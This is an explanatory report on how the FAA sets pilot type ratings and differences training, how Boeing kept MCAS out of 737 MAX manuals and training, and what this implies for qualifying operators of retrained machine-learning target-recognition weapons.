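# Aircraft type ratings, the 737 MAX's undisclosed flight software, and qualifying operators of retrained weapons

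## What a type rating certifies, and what retraining changes in a weapon

Aviation regulators approve aircraft and pilots separately. A type certificate approves an aircraft design. A type rating is a permanent entry on a pilot's certificate showing that the pilot has completed training and testing on a given type of aircraft. Manufacturers keep changing their designs for decades after approval, so regulators must also decide how much extra training a pilot needs before flying a new variant, a version of the type that differs from earlier ones but may share their type rating.

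The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which that decision went wrong. It entered airline service in May 2017 with flight software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. Boeing had not told pilots about the software. Two MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

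Weapons that use machine learning to recognize targets raise a similar difficulty. Developers can retrain the software between deployments, and it may then make different kinds of mistakes even though the operators' screen looks the same. Aviation regulators have long had to judge when a pilot's qualification on one version of an aircraft carries over to the next, so their rules are a natural place to look for guidance.

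### What a type certificate covers

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. The manufacturer submits the design, test reports and computations, and carries out flight tests. These tests must include at least 150 hours of operation, or at least 300 if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certified aircraft. The FAA must then find that the design meets the airworthiness rules, or that other factors provide an equivalent level of safety where it does not. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category.

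The certificate covers the drawings and specifications that define the design, the materials and manufacturing processes, the operating limitations, and the regulations with which the FAA has recorded compliance. It stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or ends it. Once the manufacturer has shown that a test aircraft conforms to the design, nobody may change that aircraft before the FAA tests it without the FAA's agreement. The FAA therefore knows which configuration its test results describe.

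The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates* divides changes to an approved design into two classes. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major, apart from some special categories for matters such as noise. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules. The manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat a substantially complete investigation.

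The FAA can approve many changes to an aircraft by amending its existing type certificate. It first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the first MAX on March 8, 2017, by amending that certificate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted the MAX as the twelfth derivative of the original aircraft. If the FAA finds that a change is not "significant", the manufacturer may be able to show compliance with an earlier version of a regulation instead of the latest one. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the general configuration of the aircraft or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

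### What counts as a type for a pilot

A pilot in command needs a type rating to fly any turbojet-powered airplane, any powered-lift aircraft, such as a tiltrotor, and any large aircraft other than a balloon or airship, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*. Large aircraft are those with a maximum takeoff weight above 12,500 pounds. The FAA can also require a type rating for other aircraft when it certifies their design.

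The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), a guidance document for manufacturers, describes the type rating as a "one-time, permanent endorsement". The rating records that a pilot showed competence on the type at some date, and it does not lapse when the manufacturer brings out a new variant. Airline pilots must still keep up recent experience and pass regular checks.

The scope of a type rating depends on the meaning of "type", which the January 1, 2026 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations defines in two ways under *Definitions and Abbreviations*. For the certification of aircraft, a type is a group of aircraft "which are similar in design", such as the DC-7 and DC-7C airliners of the 1950s. For the certification of pilots, a type is a specific make and basic model, "including modifications thereto that do not change its handling or flight characteristics". The pilot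 definition therefore takes account of how an aircraft flies as well as its design.

The FAA's guidance defines handling characteristics, for the purposes of that document only, as the way an aircraft responds to the rate and size of the pilot's inputs on the main flight controls. It defines flight characteristics as the aerodynamic or performance traits that a pilot can perceive in the aircraft's natural response. Even "configuration" is defined as physical features that pilots can distinguish. Under these definitions, a pilot who notices no difference in normal flying has little reason to think that the aircraft is a new type.

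This works fairly well for mechanical changes. A new galley or a stronger cargo floor doesn't change how the aircraft handles, so pilots don't need retraining for it. The approach works less well for software, because a function that acts only in rare conditions can leave ordinary handling unchanged and still matter a great deal when it acts. The FAA compares aircraft systems as well as handling when it sets training for a variant, so its process can account for them, but only if the evaluators know that the functions exist and what they do.

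When two aircraft share a type certificate, the FAA gives them the same type rating unless the training differences between them reach the highest of five levels, which run from A (reading) to E (full flight simulator). An amended certificate therefore helps a manufacturer twice. It spares the company a complete new investigation, and it puts the new variant within reach of every pilot who already holds the rating. Those pilots may still need differences training, which is the training a qualified pilot needs before flying another variant of the same type. (The FAA's own documents use "variation" for variant.)

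In one case, the FAA already ties qualification to something narrower than a type. A July 2025 amendment to the Code of Federal Regulations covers aircraft with "simplified flight controls", in which the pilot directs the flight path and automation moves the individual control surfaces. Nobody may act as pilot in command of such an aircraft without training on that specific model and an instructor's endorsement, presumably because a pilot's general skill carries over less from one model to another when automation does more of the flying. The rule still applies by model of aircraft and does not mention software releases.

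### Why airlines want variants to share a rating

Shared type ratings save airlines money. An airline whose pilots can fly every aircraft in its fleet needs fewer reserve crews and can swap aircraft at short notice without finding a new crew. Airbus (2016) advertises this for its A320 family, in which pilots can fly the A318, A319, A320 and A321 on one type rating. It lists the benefits as better use of pilots, less training, lower costs and more flying opportunities for pilots. Airbus is trying to sell aircraft, but the mechanism is simple and there is little reason to doubt the claim.

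One contract suggests what the benefit is worth. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the MAX and the previous generation, the 737 NG, interchangeably. If the FAA required a flight simulator or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse the direct training costs beyond ten hours. Whether Boeing had to pay therefore depended on the FAA's decision about training.

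*The Common/Same Type Rating*, a human-factors paper from the engineering society SAE, accepts that a shared rating lowers costs and makes scheduling easier, but points to two drawbacks. Crews who switch between flight decks that differ beyond a certain point have a higher workload and perform worse. The wish to keep a shared rating can also delay new technology, including technology that would make flying safer, presumably because a manufacturer that adds it risks losing the rating. The same wish can encourage a manufacturer to treat a real change as a small one.

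### What retraining changes

An engineer could describe the changes discussed so far, as is usually the case with changes to hand-written code. Suppose a program marks a radar contact as a missile if it flies above a certain speed and below a certain altitude. If a programmer raises the minimum speed, anyone who reads the new line can tell that it affects contacts with speeds between the old minimum and the new one. In a large program, a changed line can have effects far from where it stands, and engineers do miss some of them, but they have a list of changed lines to start from.

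A learned target-recognition model, by contrast, is a mathematical formula with a fixed structure and often millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The formula turns sensor data, such as the pixels of an image, into a score for each kind of object, and the software marks an object on the operator's screen when its score passes a threshold. Developers use an algorithm to set the parameters rather than choosing them by hand. They run the model on labeled examples and measure its errors, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce those errors, repeating the process many thousands of times.

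Retraining means changing a model's parameters by training it further on new data, such as images from the last deployment. It produces a new software version, a fixed, numbered release that includes the parameters of any learned model. Because most parameters affect the scores of most images, retraining to fix one problem can also change the scores of unrelated images.

A toy example with two parameters shows the effect. Imagine a model that marks a vehicle as armored when its score is 0.6 or more. The score combines engine heat and vehicle length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In version 4 the score is 0.6 × heat + 0.4 × length. After retraining, version 5 uses 0.4 × heat + 0.6 × length. Here are four vehicles under both versions, with invented numbers:

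| Vehicle | Heat | Length | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armored vehicle, engine running | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90, marked | 0.90, marked |
| Armored vehicle, engine cold | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48, not marked | 0.62, marked |
| Delivery van, engine running | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66, marked | 0.54, not marked |
| Parked coach | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.52, not marked | 0.68, marked |

Version 4 gets two of the four wrong, missing the cold armored vehicle and marking the van. Version 5 gets only one wrong, so it is better on average, but its one error, the coach, is a case that version 4 handled correctly. The software's purpose, threshold, display and buttons are unchanged, and a release note could truthfully describe version 5 as the same function with improved accuracy.

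With two parameters, a reader can see that the model now gives more weight to length. With millions of parameters, none of which stands for anything as easy to interpret as length, comparing the old and new values reveals very little. Developers have to run both versions on the same test images, and they will find only the disagreements that those images happen to produce. If the new data resemble the old and training starts from the old parameters, the two versions may agree almost everywhere. But nobody can tell from the list of functions and controls whether retraining has changed the model's behavior a little or a lot.

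Version 5 would probably count as the same "type" under a literal reading of the pilot's definition, because the operator's controls respond as they did before. But retraining changes the pattern of right and wrong answers, which is the closest thing such software has to handling characteristics.

### Frozen models, and the operator's problem

All of this assumes a frozen model, whose parameters developers fix at release. Any learning from deployment happens afterwards, at a developer's site, and reaches the field as a new version. Other designs change their parameters during operation, so two copies of the same system could differ within days, and instructors would have no single version to train operators on. Operators can be qualified version by version only if the model is frozen, for much the same reason that the FAA does not allow changes to a test aircraft before its tests.

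A frozen model's performance can still vary. A model trained on images of summer fields may do badly in snow even though its parameters have not changed. But with practice, an operator will at least form a mental model of how a frozen system behaves, an expectation of when it will be right, wrong or unpredictable.

An operator who trained on version 4 of the toy system knows that it marks hot vans by mistake, so she checks every small vehicle before she acts on a mark. She also knows that it misses armor with cold engines, so she searches for those vehicles herself. She has never seen it mark a parked coach. When her unit deploys with version 5, her extra checks on small vehicles mostly waste time. But if the system marks a long, cold vehicle, her training gives her no reason to doubt the mark, even though the vehicle may be a coach.

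Her commanders have roughly the choices that the FAA has with a new variant. They can treat her qualification as covering version 5, give her some form of differences training first, or adopt version-specific qualification, which would authorize her to use only the software versions on which she has trained or been assessed. The last option could leave a unit with the worse of two versions, or with no qualified operator at all, even though it is the strictest and looks the safest. Developers may also be able to retrain a model far more often than an army can retrain its people.

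Differences training also requires that somebody can describe the difference. Boeing's engineers could have described MCAS to pilots in a few sentences, but the developers of version 5 may not know that it marks coaches. Whether a military could qualify its operators version by version therefore depends on whether developers can find and describe what retraining has changed, how well people adjust once they know, and whether the training can keep pace with the releases.

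## How the FAA decides what training a new aircraft variant needs

When a manufacturer develops a new variant, its staff write the first description of how that variant (the "candidate aircraft" in FAA terms) differs from the aircraft pilots already fly (the "base aircraft"). The FAA's Flight Standardization Board (FSB) then evaluates the candidate aircraft, decides whether pilots can fly it on their existing type rating, and sets the minimum differences training.

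The board works from Advisory Circular 120-53C, issued in September 2025, which also defines a type rating. The first edition, from May 1991, covered crew qualification on large airliners. The procedure then varied between manufacturers and projects for years, until the FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2008) replaced that edition and added the last of the six pilot tests in use today. The FAA issued another edition in 2013 and was using it when it evaluated the 737 MAX in 2016. The FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2016), which amended the 2013 edition that October, left the tests largely unchanged. The 2025 edition, which responds partly to the aircraft certification act that Congress passed in 2020 after the MAX crashes, changes who takes the tests and what manufacturers should tell the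 board.

### Guidance and binding rules

The FAA states that conforming to an advisory circular is voluntary, and a manufacturer may propose another way of meeting the regulations. The binding rules are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 61.31 specifies which aircraft require a type rating, and the FAA uses the Flight Standardization Board (FSB) to decide which rating an aircraft gets.

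Section 121.418 covers differences training at airlines. Once the FAA finds that a variant needs this training, the training must match the initial training on the type, except for any subjects, maneuvers or procedures that the FAA finds unnecessary. The full course is therefore the default, and the FAA uses the board's evaluation to excuse pilots from most of it.

The guidance is described as voluntary, but the FAA inspector responsible for an airline uses the board's published report on each aircraft when deciding whether to approve the airline's training program. In 2008 the FAA told inspectors that they needed authorization from headquarters to approve a program outside the board's recommendations. Headquarters could agree if the airline showed an equivalent level of safety.

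### Five levels of training and five of checking

The board grades each difference between the base and candidate aircraft on a scale from A to E, once for the training that pilots need and once for the check that follows. It writes the two grades as a pair, so C/B means Level C training and Level B checking. The FAA defines the levels roughly as follows:

| Level | Training | Differences it suits | Checking |
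|---|---|---|---|
| A | Self-study, such as a bulletin or a revised manual page | Minor ones that pilots understand once they know about them | None at the time of training |
| B | A lecture, video or computer tutorial | Similar systems that still need explanation or emphasis | An oral or written test, or a self-test in the tutorial |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems | Single systems, procedures or tasks that pilots must master | A check on a similar device |
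| D | Practice on a device that can fly maneuvers in real time | Skills that pilots must use together | A check of the differences in realistic flight scenarios |
| E | A high-grade full flight simulator, or the aircraft | Differences so large that pilots need a high-fidelity environment | Normally a full proficiency check |

For Level A training, the airline gives pilots a document, and the FAA assumes they have understood it. No examiner checks this until the pilot's next regular proficiency check, and possibly not even then. The FAA therefore allows Level A in only a few situations. It covers new versions of systems that the pilot has already shown the ability to understand and use, such as an updated engine, and differences that a pilot can't miss in the cockpit, such as a radio panel that has moved. It also covers changes that alter procedures little or not at all, as long as safety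 does not suffer if the pilot never reads the information or forgets it. The FAA's example is a new engine mount that lets pilots feel more vibration in descent.

It isn't entirely clear which changes the condition about forgetting covers. The FAA's main text attaches it to changes with little effect on procedures, but its summary table lists it among the general conditions for Level A. The difference would matter a lot for weapons. A retrained target-recognition model is a new version of a system the operator already knows how to use, so under the main text's reading a bulletin would be enough. But an operator who forgets that version 5 marks parked coaches as armor could accept such a mark, so version 5 clearly fails the condition if it applies.

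The boundary between Levels C and D depends on whether pilots can learn the new skill separately. A different flight management system, the computer that handles navigation, can be a Level C difference because pilots can practice entering routes without flying. Level D is for skills that pilots have to combine, such as handling the aircraft while managing a new system during an approach. Airlines may use a better device than the level requires, but they can't use a lower-level method.

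Level E training doesn't always lead to a separate type rating. Pilots may need it to use a head-up display, which projects flight data into their line of sight, and still keep the same rating.

Regular checks cover only a sample of procedures, so a pilot could go for years without practicing a rare emergency. The board can require pilots to practice or demonstrate such procedures within a set period, but only for emergencies it knows about.

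### How separate differences become one requirement

The FAA illustrates the grading with sample tables for an unnamed pair of aircraft. Here are five of the entries:

| Difference | Changes flight characteristics | Changes procedures | Training | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight director bars start at 12° instead of 8° | No | No | A | A |
| Pilots tune radios through a new unit | No | Yes | C | A |
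| Pilots can see engine readings on either of the new units | No | Yes | C | C |
| Autopilot has an optional saturation alert | No | Yes | B | B |
| Speedbrake has variable positions | Yes | Yes | D | D |

The flight director is a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot what pitch and bank to fly. When the bars start at a different angle on takeoff, the pilot still follows them as before, so a bulletin is enough. The new radio unit changes what pilots do with their hands, so the FAA wants them to practice on a device, but they don't need a check afterwards. The speedbrake is the only one of the five that changes how the aircraft flies. Pilots have to learn to use it while managing speed and descent, so they need a device that responds in real time.

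To find the overall requirement, the board takes the highest grade in each column. The flight director and the radio unit alone would give C/A. Adding the engine readings would raise it to C/C, and adding the speedbrake raises it to D/D. An airline can still cover the flight director in a bulletin, because the overall grade sets the minimum for the move as a whole and each item keeps its own grade. If the two aircraft share a type certificate, they also share a type rating, because the training doesn't exceed Level D.

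Taking the highest grade is simple but ignores how many differences there are. Twenty Level A differences still produce Level A, even though a pilot could easily forget several of them. Small steps between variants can also add up. In 2016, the FAA gave an example using typical requirements for the Boeing 737. Pilots moving from the original 737-100 and -200 to the -300, -400 and -500 needed C/C, and those moving from that group to the -600 through -900 needed C/B, or D/C for one kind of flight display. But pilots moving directly from the oldest group to the newest needed D/D.

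If a manufacturer compares each variant only with the one before it, each difference can be small even when the newest aircraft differs greatly from the first. The FAA now tells manufacturers and evaluators to choose a base aircraft that shows both the most significant differences and the total changes made over the design's life. Comparisons between versions of a retrained model would need the same precaution, because an operator may have last trained several versions ago.

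### The tests

The board uses up to six tests, T1 to T6, and runs only those that it needs. Before any flights, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on the procedures, on the number of pilots and on how to interpret each possible result. The pilots for T1 and T2 have training and recent experience on the base aircraft, and no training at all on the candidate. Four of the tests decide the differences level:

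| Test | Pilots' training on the candidate | If they pass | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None | Level A or B | Usually on to T2 and T3 |
| T2 | None | On to T3, with Level D as the ceiling | Level E, a separate type rating, and on to T5 |
| T3 | The proposed differences training | The board confirms the proposed training and checking | Better training and a retest, or Level E |
| T5 | The proposed full course, or a shorter one for pilots of a related aircraft | The board recommends the course for the new rating | A revised course and usually a retest |

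A manufacturer asks for T1 when it expects reading or classroom instruction to be enough. The pilots first take a flight check in the base aircraft, which gives the evaluators a baseline, and then one in the candidate aircraft that covers the differences. If the manufacturer expects to need more than Level B training, it can go directly to T2.

In T2, the pilots fly selected maneuvers from a normal proficiency check, including some with failures or other abnormal conditions, first in the base aircraft and then in the candidate. The evaluators judge the pilots' flying by the usual standards and assess how much harder the pilots find the maneuvers in the candidate. A safety pilot from the manufacturer can read checklists, set up systems and handle other routine tasks, but can't help with anything related to the aircraft's handling.

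For T3, the manufacturer gives the pilots its proposed differences training, and evaluators check the pilots. The pilots then fly realistic airline trips with typical weather, routes and air traffic control. The FAA adds these trips because a check is highly structured and covers only a small part of a pilot's knowledge. Evaluators use the trips to look at equipment faults, switching between variants, and errors that the differences might cause. If the pilots fail because the training was poor, the manufacturer can improve it and try again with different pilots, since the original pilots' results would mostly reflect what they learned from the first attempt.

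The other two tests, T4 and T6, deal with recent practice. An airline or manufacturer can use T4 to argue for longer intervals between practice sessions, for example after a new simulator becomes available. If the pilots fail, the existing intervals stay. In T6, pilots refresh their skills on the base aircraft and then make at least three takeoffs and landings without the autopilot in a candidate aircraft they have never trained on. If they do well enough, takeoffs and landings in one aircraft can count toward the recent experience that pilots need in the other.

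In 2016 the FAA required pilots to fly T1 and T2 in the candidate aircraft. The 2025 edition lets the board use a full flight simulator for both, if the simulator represents the production aircraft well enough. Simulators are safer and cheaper, and evaluators can use them to set up failures that would be dangerous in the air, but simulator builders can reproduce only the functions they know about.

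### Why failing T2 brings a separate type rating

The pilots in T2 rely only on their experience in the base aircraft, so their results show how far that experience carries over. If they fly the maneuvers acceptably, the FAA considers the two aircraft similar enough in handling to share a rating. The remaining differences are mostly in systems and procedures, which pilots can learn from bulletins, classes and training devices.

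If the pilots fail, the FAA concludes that the two aircraft either handle very differently in a critical phase of flight or differ in so many smaller ways that pilots need training in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Such training is Level E by definition, which is too much for a shared rating, so the candidate aircraft gets its own. This also fits the definition of a type used for pilot ratings, which depends on how an aircraft flies.

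If a variant fails T2, the manufacturer can still use the data to justify a shorter type rating course for pilots who already fly the base aircraft, since the two aircraft have some things in common. A manufacturer that fails a test at Level D can improve its training and try again at Level D, or accept Level E. It can propose a lower level only after something substantial has changed, such as the aircraft's design or the training methods.

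Manufacturers have a strong reason to make a new variant handle like the old one, because otherwise it may require a separate rating. Similar handling also benefits pilots by making aircraft predictable, and the FAA lists common design among the aims of its process. But a manufacturer can create some of this similarity with software that moves the flight controls. Pilots in T2 may then notice no difference because the software is working, and the test will not show what happens when the software fails.

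### Approval without a flight test

The board can settle the type rating for many changes by analysis, without involving test pilots. It can do this if a change does not affect handling or flight characteristics, makes no significant difference to how pilots operate the systems, and needs no more than Level A or B training. Typical examples are a higher maximum weight, more passenger seats, converting a passenger aircraft to carry cargo, and an engine change that does not require significant redesign of the flight controls. The FAA says that in most cases it "should be obvious" that a change will not affect handling. If it isn't obvious, the board can get data from the FAA's engineers or the manufacturer's flight tests.

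Sending pilots up to confirm that extra seats do not change how an aircraft flies would be wasteful, so allowing analysis instead is reasonable in principle. The risk is in misjudging which changes are that obvious. The FAA seems to have become more careful about this. In 2016 it allowed analysis if handling had not changed "significantly" and listed avionics upgrades among the typical cases. In 2025 it dropped "significantly" from that condition and changed the entry to "minor" avionics upgrades. But the board's chair can still replace the T2 flights with analysis if handling has not changed significantly. Avionics upgrades often consist of new software, and someone has to decide whether an upgrade is minor before any pilot has tried it.

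### Differences that nobody lists

Every step so far depends on the manufacturer's list of differences. The manufacturer chooses the aircraft to compare, identifies the differences that affect pilot training, and proposes a level for each. It also proposes the tests, the criteria for passing and the training. The board can reject any of this and set stricter requirements, and it sends its draft findings to airlines, pilots' associations and others for comment. There is no obvious alternative to starting with the manufacturer, because nobody else knows the design well enough to describe it.

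The FAA assigns a level only to differences that could affect flight safety or what pilots need to know or be able to do. If the manufacturer decides that a function is of no concern to pilots, it can leave the function out of the table of differences, and the function then gets no level and no training. The board takes the highest level in the table, so an omitted function cannot raise the result.

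The tests are a weak safeguard against this kind of omission. A function that activates only after a sensor fails, or at the edge of the aircraft's normal range, may never activate in T2 unless the evaluators know to trigger it. For the airline trips in T3, the FAA tells evaluators to consider how likely each failure is, what it could lead to and how soon pilots would notice it. They can't assess a function's failures this way if they don't know the function exists.

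The FAA prefers manufacturers to finish their reliability flights before the board's evaluation, but lets them do both at the same time. The board may then have to work without the final flight manual, or repeat its tests after a failure. If the manufacturer changes a function after the pilots' tests and does not tell the board, the test results apply only to an earlier version of the aircraft.

An FAA advisory committee, the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee, also complained in *Revisions to the Flight Standardization Board Report Template* (2019) that the FAA's 2016 amendment had narrowed what the board publishes. The committee noted that manufacturers' own difference tables contain "significantly more data" than the FAA's. It wanted the board's reports at least to refer to those tables, so that airlines could compare their training with a fuller list. The committee was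 speaking partly for manufacturers and airlines that use the reports abroad, so it had its own reasons to want longer reports. The proposal would not reveal a function that the manufacturer had also left out of its own table.

The 2025 edition is meant to address the omission itself. For a variant on an existing type certificate, the FAA now asks the manufacturer to list the design attributes that might affect pilots, judge how much each one matters, and provide the data behind that judgment. It also asks for the data, "if any", on attributes the manufacturer found to have no impact. The FAA can then question decisions that would previously have stayed inside the company. But the FAA uses "should" here, which in this document marks a recommendation. A manufacturer that dismissed a function without studying it would have no data to send, and a function that nobody thought to assess would still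 be missing from the list.

The FAA also asks manufacturers of large transport airplanes for safety-critical information about any system that controls a safety-critical function or changes the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. This includes software that the airplane needs to meet the handling rules. The information should cover what the system is for, how it can fail, and how the crew can tell what it is doing. The FAA ties this disclosure to a federal statute, so the request does not rest on the advisory circular alone. For larger airliners, manufacturers should also explain why they expect pilots to respond correctly to a malfunction, and how long pilots have before it gets worse.

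These requests work better for hidden software than a list of visible differences does, because a manufacturer must consider what a system can do even if pilots would rarely notice it. But the requests rely on engineers who know what the system does, and the developers of a retrained model may not.

### Which pilots take the tests

The results also depend on who flies the tests. In 2016 the FAA used pilots from its own staff for every test except T6, and the T1 pilots were members of the board. FAA inspectors may not be typical of the pilots who will fly the aircraft every day, and a difference that an experienced inspector handles easily could overwhelm a new copilot.

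The FAA now states that tests of airliners with 30 or more passenger seats, and of cargo aircraft derived from them, include pilots of varying experience from U.S. and foreign airlines that expect to operate the aircraft. FAA staff still take part, and the board still decides whether the pilots passed. The change should make the results a better guide to how ordinary crews will cope. But the manufacturer proposes the industry pilots, subject to the board's approval, and the FAA sets no minimum number. A test with only a handful of pilots could easily miss a problem that affects one pilot in twenty.

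When the board selects pilots, it also considers what they should not know, so that their background does not bias the test. An engineer who had worked on a new function would be a poor choice for T2, which is meant to show what happens when a pilot expects the old aircraft. Similarly, a weapon crew that had helped test a retrained model could tell its developers little about how a crew trained on the previous version would react to it.

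### Software versions and review times

The board can revise its report after the aircraft enters service if the manufacturer modifies the aircraft or adds equipment, or if experience shows that the training is inadequate. The draft report template that the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee reviewed in 2019 includes sample wording for a revision that adds a numbered version of the avionics software. Each evaluation of revised software gets its own paragraph, and the sample refers readers to an appendix for the training, checking and practice that the version requires. Although it was only a draft, the template shows that the FAA was prepared to attach training requirements to a software version. The version in the sample adds a synthetic view of the outside world to the main display, a feature that pilots can see and an instructor can describe.

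Airlines often fly several variants at once, and in 2016 the FAA told inspectors to watch for "subtle differences" between aircraft that could lead pilots into serious errors. Inspectors also had to make sure that pilots weren't given too much information about differences and didn't forget it or apply it to the wrong aircraft. A weapon operator who moved between units with different software versions could make the same mistakes, with fewer visible cues about which version was running.

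The FAA estimated in 2016 that its inspectors could approve many uncontroversial Level A changes to an airline's program within a few days, while complex programs covering many aircraft could take months. It considered 60 days' notice enough for most. This works for airlines because their aircraft change slowly. If a weapon's developers released a retrained model every month, two more versions would arrive by the end of a 60-day review of the first.

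## How MCAS was left out of the manuals and the training

The FAA's evaluation of a new variant starts from the manufacturer's list of differences. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the agency's published report on 737 MAX training.

Two accounts explain how MCAS was left out of the manuals and the training. One is a report by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The other is a detailed statement of facts that Boeing admitted in a January 2021 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. One party's staff wrote the committee's report, and Boeing had its own reasons to settle with prosecutors, but both accounts rely heavily on emails and messages that Boeing employees wrote at the time.

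### Why the MAX needed MCAS

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, said at an October 2019 hearing that a major customer had told Boeing it would buy from Airbus, whose aircraft used less fuel and would not require the customer's pilots to retrain (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing one.

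The 737 sits unusually low because Boeing designed it in the 1960s, when ground crews often loaded bags by hand. The engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG, hung only 17 inches above the ground. To fit larger engines on the MAX, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

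The change caused trouble in the wind-up turn, a sharp, corkscrew-like turn at high speed. Airline pilots aren't expected to fly it, but test pilots must before the FAA will certify an aircraft. The force a pilot feels on the control column must change smoothly during the turn, but on the MAX the resistance slackened as the pilot pulled back. Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When that did not solve the problem, it turned to software.

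MCAS worked only when the wing flaps were up and the autopilot was off. If a sensor near the nose measured an angle of attack above a set limit, the flight control computer moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder to hold the turn, as in the older 737 that MAX pilots already knew. In a 2014 presentation to Southwest Airlines, Boeing described the resulting handling as "similar to 737-800", an NG model.

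The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so repeatedly. Boeing had already built an MCAS with more safeguards for an Air Force refueling tanker, the KC-46. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the control column. MAX pilots instead had to recognize that the stabilizer was moving when it shouldn't and follow an emergency procedure to cut off its motors.

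### The money that depended on Level B

Boeing wanted the FAA to require no more than Level B training for NG pilots moving to the MAX. Pilots can finish a Level B course in a few hours on a computer or tablet. For training in a full flight simulator, pilots have to travel to one, and the airline loses the revenue they would have earned by flying. The airline may also have to buy simulators that cost millions of dollars each. Boeing admitted in its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that saving airlines these costs was the main reason for its Level B objective.

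Boeing also had its own money at stake, because it had promised Southwest the $1 million per aircraft. DeFazio put the cost at $300 million for that contract alone and suggested that other contracts might have had the same provision, though he cited none.

Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told committee staff that Level B was "a design objective" and that the decision belonged to the FAA. Both statements are true, but Boeing also treated the outcome as settled. A September 2013 presentation by Mark Forkner, then a technical pilot on the 737 program, listed a maximum of Level B among the program's "Ground Rules". In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing stated without caveat in a press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course. An official at the avionics supplier Rockwell Collins later asked the FAA whether it had agreed to this, which it had not.

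The goal of keeping Level B training also affected which safety features the aircraft had. Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because pilots might need simulator training to use it. When engineers proposed new flight control alerts in 2014, a senior employee warned that losing Level B would have "very severe consequences" for the MAX. That November, a colleague told Forkner that nothing could be allowed to jeopardize Level B. A month later Forkner, who by then led the team that dealt with the FAA's training evaluators, wrote that he would take the blame if Boeing lost it, and that the loss would cost "tens of millions of dollars".

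The agreement calls him "Boeing Employee-1", but his job and emails match those the committee attributes to Forkner. After the MAX entered service, he boasted that he had saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money by talking airlines out of simulator training.

### The plan to call MCAS part of speed trim

In May 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. The 737 already had a speed trim system, which also moved the stabilizer automatically. According to the meeting's record in a Boeing database, "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money through changes to manuals and training. The employees considered dropping the name MCAS.

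Boeing employees decided to keep the name inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. According to an email of June 7, 2013, they were concerned that stressing that MCAS was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They checked the plan with an authorized representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allows to do certification work on its behalf, who agreed.

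Boeing has argued that it did not hide MCAS. Its lawyers told the committee in 2020 that employees had often mentioned the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. The committee accepted that MCAS was technically part of speed trim and that Boeing had told the FAA it existed, but noted that no senior officials attended the meeting. The email is still strong evidence of motive, because its author was explaining the plan to colleagues long before the first crash. But it only shows that group's motive, and doesn't establish that Boeing's leaders ordered a cover-up.

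A Boeing design memo from November 2012 included a mock-up of a cockpit light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate. Boeing later dropped this light and used the existing speed trim failure light instead. Pilots would have learned from the MCAS light that the system existed, and instructors would have had to explain what it was for. The light would not have warned pilots that MCAS was activating when it shouldn't, which is what happened in both crashes.

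### How an assumption about pilots led to a single sensor

Boeing needed to decide how dangerous it would be if MCAS moved the stabilizer by mistake. In late 2012, two of its test pilots tested this failure in a simulator during a wind-up turn. One reacted in about four seconds, with help from the other crew member. The other took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures expected to kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft.

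An engineer then asked colleagues which case to plan for. If pilots trained on the system would react quickly, Boeing could rate the failure "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. If some pilots would not, Boeing should rate it catastrophic. Boeing chose "hazardous". In internal documents from 2015 to 2018, it justified this by assuming that pilots would have "training to recognize the runaway" and use teamwork, and also noted that a slow reaction would be catastrophic.

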